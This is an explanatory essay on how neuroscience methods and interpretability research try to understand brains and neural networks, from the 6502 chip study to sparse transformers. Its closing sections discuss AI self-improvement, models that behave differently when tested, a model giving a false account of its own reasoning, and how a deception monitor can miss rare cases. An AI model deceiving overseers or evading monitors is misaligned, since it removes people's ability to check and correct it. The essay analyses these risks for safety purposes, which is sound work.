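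Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's early games console. Engineers had built the simulation by photographing the chip and tracing every connection, and it was accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated the chip's 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, as neurons and each game as a behaviour.

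Such a chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. The part that adds consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. A good method should recover at least some of this hierarchy.

The researchers first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. The remaining 385 mattered to only one or two games. These do simple jobs, such as adding, that some games need during startup and others don't, so it would be misleading to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers that somebody has hit with a hammer.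 She learns that a computer needs its video card to display a picture, but not how the card produces one.

Recording the chip's activity was no more helpful. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel, but none of the five that the researchers present directly helps set it. The average activity of whole areas showed rhythms like brain waves, but these rhythms were a by-product of the computation. A statistical test for influence between areas correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

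The researchers also summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some of these matched the clock that keeps the chip in step and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip computes. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) makes the same point about decoders, the classifiers that read information out of brain activity. A decoder can show that a region contains some information without showing how the brain produced it or uses it. The study of look-ahead in Leela's chess network avoided this problem by also changing the network's activity.

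The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison with a chip "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). Brains have many backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn, and in a brain "the software is the hardware". Yet many of the differences should have made the chip easier to study. It has one kind of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and the researchers could record or remove anything. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that these methods can produce convincing but uninformative results, though weaker evidence of how often they do so in brains.

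The test was also hard because nobody was playing the games, so the only behaviour was starting up, which uses a large part of the chip. Jonas and Kording say the lesions might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation.

### Starting from the task

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) replied in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that the experiment lacked a hypothesis about what the chip was doing, and that more data wouldn't have helped without one. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the game's figures move, when the score changes and how the joystick affects them, then ask how the chip produces each of these behaviors.

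The best example from Krakauer and colleagues is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress suggested that a brain might do this by comparing when the sound reaches each ear. In his model, signals from the two ears travel towards each other along a row of neurons, and each neuron fires only if both signals reach it at the same time. If the sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, the signals meet at the neuron where the left signal has taken 100 microseconds longer to arrive, so the position of that neuron indicates the sound's direction. Researchers later found much of this arrangement in owls, and Krakauer and colleagues doubt that recordings and anatomy would have revealed it without the theory.

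Gerbils, however, solve the same problem with a different algorithm. Studying the task suggests what to look for, but researchers still have to look inside each animal to find out which algorithm it uses.

Jonas and Kording partly agree. They say that somebody who already understood binary numbers might find an adder in the chip by controlling a small region's inputs and watching its outputs. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes doing this from the bottom up. A researcher could stimulate single transistors, then groups of them, and work out the logic gates, the adders and finally the whole hierarchy. In a brain, the hard step would be moving from single neurons to groups, because nobody knows which groups count as modules or whether the brain has such a hierarchy.

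Starting from behaviour is also risky, because people invented words such as "attention" and "memory" long before they knew anything about neurons. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) quotes the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's warning that there is "little guarantee" that such terms correspond to distinct mechanisms in the brain. A researcher who looks for the part of a language model that "plans" may face the same problem. The work on modular addition avoided this problem because the task had an exact mathematical definition.

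### A brain region for Pokémon

In 2019, Jesse Gomez and colleagues scanned the brains of adults who had played Pokémon games heavily as children. Part of their visual cortex responded more strongly to Pokémon characters than the same part did in people who hadn't played, and it was in a similar place in each player. Evolution can't have prepared a region for characters that first appeared in 1996. The researchers' explanation was that children look at a small handheld screen with the centre of their vision, and this part of the cortex already favoured images there.

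The commenter who denies there is a master algorithm cites the Pokémon finding as a reason to doubt claims that a brain region is "for" anything. A brain scan compares responses to a few kinds of picture, and the region may respond just as strongly to something nobody tested. Even if damage to the region made Pokémon harder to recognise, we wouldn't know how the region recognises them or what else it does. To establish what a region does, researchers need to test a wide range of inputs, change the region's activity and predict what will happen.

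Researchers can misread artificial networks in the same way. Someone who tested Claude 3.5 Haiku only on academic references might have concluded that the part of the model that adds 6 and 9 was for citations.

Removing a part can also have the opposite of the expected effect. Benster describes a study of larval zebrafish in which researchers destroyed cells in an area they thought was important for swimming, and the fish started swimming more often. Destroying a region could have this effect if the region restrains the behaviour, or if it affects the behaviour only indirectly.

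### The fly's wiring diagram

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986. Three decades later, Krakauer and colleagues still described our understanding of how its wiring produces its behaviour as "frustratingly incomplete". In October 2024, an international team published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, covering about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

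Researchers have already used the fly's wiring diagram to make some successful predictions. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule of adding up its inputs and firing when the total passes a threshold. The number of synapses determined the strength of each connection. When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. It also identified neurons that make the fly groom its antennae.

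These are fairly direct routes from a sensation to a movement. The simulated neurons don't learn, and the model leaves out much of the chemistry that changes a fly's behaviour when it is hungry or tired. It can't predict everything a living fly will do in a day.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues combined the wiring diagram with a hypothesis about the task, which let them predict much about vision that they couldn't have predicted from the wiring alone. They took the connections among 64 types of neuron from the diagram but didn't know the neurons' properties or the strengths of their synapses, so they used gradient descent to find values that let the network detect motion. The activity of the simulated neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

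Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this gap theoretically. They found that networks with identical wiring can often behave very differently if their neurons have different properties, but that recording a small share of the neurons can remove much of the uncertainty.

People who study language models don't have these problems, because they know every weight and the exact rule each unit follows, and can repeat any experiment as often as they like. But they lack a shorter description of what all those weights do.

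### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest looking for understanding in a network's architecture, training objective and learning rule. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn how these three parts work and adapt them to new problems. But no one can explain in comparable detail how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

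Lillicrap and Kording compare two board games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have written many books of advice on Go without finding a similarly short set of rules for never losing. However many rules a Go player learns, the remaining ones still contain a lot of useful information. Lillicrap and Kording expect a system with human abilities to be even harder to compress than a Go program, because people can play Go and do many other things. In their example, an ordinary adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones, and no short principle implies all of these facts.

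Davis could accept all of this, because it concerns stored knowledge, not the procedure that uses it. Their figures also allow for fairly short descriptions. They report that networks trained to classify photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories can't readily be reduced below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 1.6 million bits, only five times as long as a thousand-line program. But nobody can read the smaller networks either, so a description can be short without being understandable.

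Some neuroscientists hope for a middle level of description, like the temperature and pressure of a gas, which let a physicist predict its behaviour without tracking each atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work for complicated abilities, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while each neuron may be different and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They concede that someone may one day invent a language for describing trained networks compactly, but their test is whether an engineer could use it to write a strong Go program directly, without training a network.

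Until then, they recommend asking how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. This approach makes sense for building another learner, but it is less useful for predicting what a particular network will do, because training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can organise the same skills differently. An engineer who knows the entire training procedure may still not know whether a particular network has learned to cheat on a test.

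### How hard it is to find a circuit

To explain a behaviour, researchers often start by looking for a circuit that can produce it without the rest of the network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved that finding the smallest such circuit is NP-hard, even in a plain network with no attention. This means no known method can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

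They proved it by turning another hard problem into a circuit search. Given a list of who knows whom at a party, the problem is to find a group of k guests who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues show how to build a network with one unit for each guest, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. That network has a working circuit of

k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

units only if the party includes such a group. For a group of four, this is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 units. Anybody who had a fast method for finding the smallest circuit in any network could therefore also find the group quickly.

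Looking only for small circuits doesn't solve the problem. A network with 1,000 units has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible circuits of ten units, and checking a billion of them every second would take more than eight million years. A cleverer method could skip many of them, but the proofs imply, under a standard assumption, that limiting the circuit's size isn't enough for any method to control the growth in running time. The result holds whether the circuit has to match the network on one input or on every input. The researchers also proved that finding useful approximations is computationally intractable in general.

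These results concern the worst case. The proofs use networks built to encode hard problems, and a network trained on real data may be much easier to analyse. Training a network to fit its data perfectly is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet gradient descent usually does well enough. Researchers rarely need the smallest possible circuit, either. Nikankin and colleagues found circuits for arithmetic by ranking neurons by their effects, and it doesn't matter much if a few of those neurons were unnecessary.

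A researcher with a good hypothesis can also skip much of the search. If she suspects that a network carries digits when it adds, she can test a few places for that signal instead of comparing every possible circuit. The proofs show only that complete access to the weights doesn't guarantee an efficient way to find short algorithms, not that networks lack them. Even with a fast search, a researcher would still have to explain what the circuit does.

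### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers who study language models disagree about how much of a model they should try to explain. Leo Gao of OpenAI has defended the ambitious goal of understanding networks completely. The argument for this goal is that tests cover only the situations researchers think of, while someone who knows the mechanism can work out what the network will do in other situations. The binary adder that MIPS recovered is a small example, because the researchers could prove it worked for numbers of any length.

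Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from this goal in December 2025. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and led the study of modular addition, announced with his colleagues that they would focus on problems that matter for safety and judge their methods by measurable results. They recommended trying the simplest method first. Earlier that year, the team had tested sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into parts that people can often interpret. Using these parts to detect harmful requests worked less well than using a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity.

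Nanda's change of direction was a decision about priorities and does not prove that full understanding is impossible. A classifier that detects harmful requests is useful even if nobody knows how the model answers them. But the decision is notable because few people have explained a trained network as thoroughly as he has.

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues tried making networks that are easier to read in the first place. They trained small transformers on computer code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so each unit had only a few connections. One of the networks had to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. The researchers could trace how it did this:

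1. Units in an early layer detect a quotation mark and record whether it is single or double.
2. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.
3. The network outputs a matching mark.

On the tasks tested, the circuits in these sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Some of the complexity of an ordinary network's circuits therefore comes from how developers train it, not from the complexity of the world it models. At least for simple tasks, this weakens the commenter's view that networks are hard to read because they have so much to represent.

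However, OpenAI's researchers estimated that the sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks with similar abilities, partly because today's chips are bad at skipping zeros. Making a network readable thus increased the computation by nearly as much as the commenter says no trick could ever save. The researchers also had trouble keeping larger networks readable.

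### Whether a legible design was available

Some people blame the difficulty of understanding AI on deep learning, and wish that researchers had built intelligence from parts they understood. One LessWrong writer defended this wish by arguing that if interpretability researchers can translate a network into a readable program, somebody could in principle have written that program without the network.

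Another writer replied that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, many networks have an exactly equivalent decision tree, which answers a question by asking a series of simpler ones. But the tree may be enormous, and for many tasks a method that builds trees directly would not find it in a reasonable time. Gradient descent can reach a good network because information from each small change helps determine the next one.

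Chess partly supports both writers. Programmers wrote evaluation rules by hand for decades, and those rules were good enough for Deep Blue to beat Kasparov. They might have improved much further if neural networks hadn't replaced them. But chess has exact rules and a small board, and language is much less orderly. The commenter regards the early attempts to build AI from symbolic rules as evidence that it was never possible to build AI in a form people can read. Those attempts had far less computing power than developers have today, so we can't tell from them what the same approach would achieve now.

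A more modest proposal is to keep deep learning but divide a system into separate networks, such as one that predicts the world and another that chooses goals, with narrow connections between them. Engineers could then inspect what passes from one to the other. They would still have trouble interpreting the network that predicts the world, but they might be able to understand the goals. This would improve safety if none of the goals ended up in the predictor during training. Developers would also have to accept any loss of performance, and a company competing closely with others might refuse.

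A fully readable system might also be easier to correct. One LessWrong reader imagined a chatbot written entirely in Python, with a list of facts that an engineer could edit. If she changed the home of penguins from Antarctica to Canada, the chatbot would also put penguins in its poems about Canada. Such a program would certainly be long, and the reader's question of whether it could match a language model remains open.

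### An AI that rewrites itself

If a trained network contained a program that did the same work with much less computation, an AI system might find it by studying its own weights. It could then run faster, use the freed computation to study itself further, and improve quickly without new hardware. The person who made the argument about bone and steel expected something like this. People who worry about a sudden increase in AI abilities therefore have a reason to care whether such a program exists.

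The possible gain depends on how much of the network the AI can replace. Suppose that it understands parts that use a fraction p of the computation and rebuilds them as code that costs almost nothing. The whole system then runs

1/(1 − p)

times as fast. For the neurons that Llama3-8B uses in one arithmetic operation, p is about 0.005, so the gain is half a per cent. Replacing 90 per cent of a network would make it ten times as fast. A thousandfold gain would require replacing 99.9 per cent of it, including nearly all the judgement and knowledge that nobody has described briefly.

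An AI might be much better than people at taking a neural network apart. It could run millions of experiments on a copy of itself, and it wouldn't need an explanation simple enough for a person to understand. AI agents have already translated one small network into Python, although it was an unusually easy case. So human failures are only weak evidence about what a more capable system could do, but even that system couldn't find a short, fast program if none exists.

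If trained networks contain no master algorithm, or if it can't be extracted, an AI would lose one route to rapid self-improvement but still have others. It could write better training code, choose better data or invent a better architecture, which are the methods behind the large efficiency gains so far. An AI doesn't need to understand its own weights to do any of this, just as an engineer doesn't need to understand her own brain to design a better computer.

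### Safety with partial understanding

A reader who accepted much of the commenter's argument found it alarming. If nobody can understand a system smarter than people, the reader wrote, nobody could feel safe handing over control to it. The commenter replied that there are ways to make AI safe without a precise account of its mechanisms. Engineers can predict where a rocket will be at a given moment, but the commenter expects looser guarantees for AI, such as that training will reliably produce a result within an acceptable range.

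This reply depends on training being predictable in the ways that matter. Encouragingly, networks with different starting weights often learn similar structures, such as arranging numbers in a circle. But networks can behave alike on ordinary tests and differ elsewhere. The Pizza algorithm for modular addition usually gives the right answer, and a tester who didn't know about it might never check the pairs of numbers that cause its errors. In a more capable system, a similar untested failure might appear only when the system has access to something valuable.

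Partial understanding can help find such blind spots. A developer who knows how a model represents a harmful request can watch for that pattern without understanding the rest of the model. Doctors similarly used aspirin safely for decades before anybody knew how it relieved pain. But they had observed many patients, and aspirin works the same way whether or not it is being tested, while an AI that could recognise a test might behave differently during it.

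The unexplained part of a network is a more serious problem for safety than for science. Explaining 95 per cent of a model's behaviour is a scientific success, but a dangerous behaviour could be rare enough to fall within the other 5 per cent. Asking the model to explain itself won't necessarily fill the gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it adds, even though there was no apparent reason for deception.

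Suppose a monitor correctly flags 99 per cent of a model's deceptive answers but also flags 1 per cent of its honest ones, and that one answer in 100,000 is deceptive. Out of 10 million answers, the monitor will catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 100,000 false alarms. The developer could then run a slower, more careful check on the flagged answers, and the system would be much safer than with no monitor. One deceptive answer would still get through. A company that uses the model to answer customers' questions could probably accept that, but one missed answer could be a disaster if the model is writing the code that monitors its successor.
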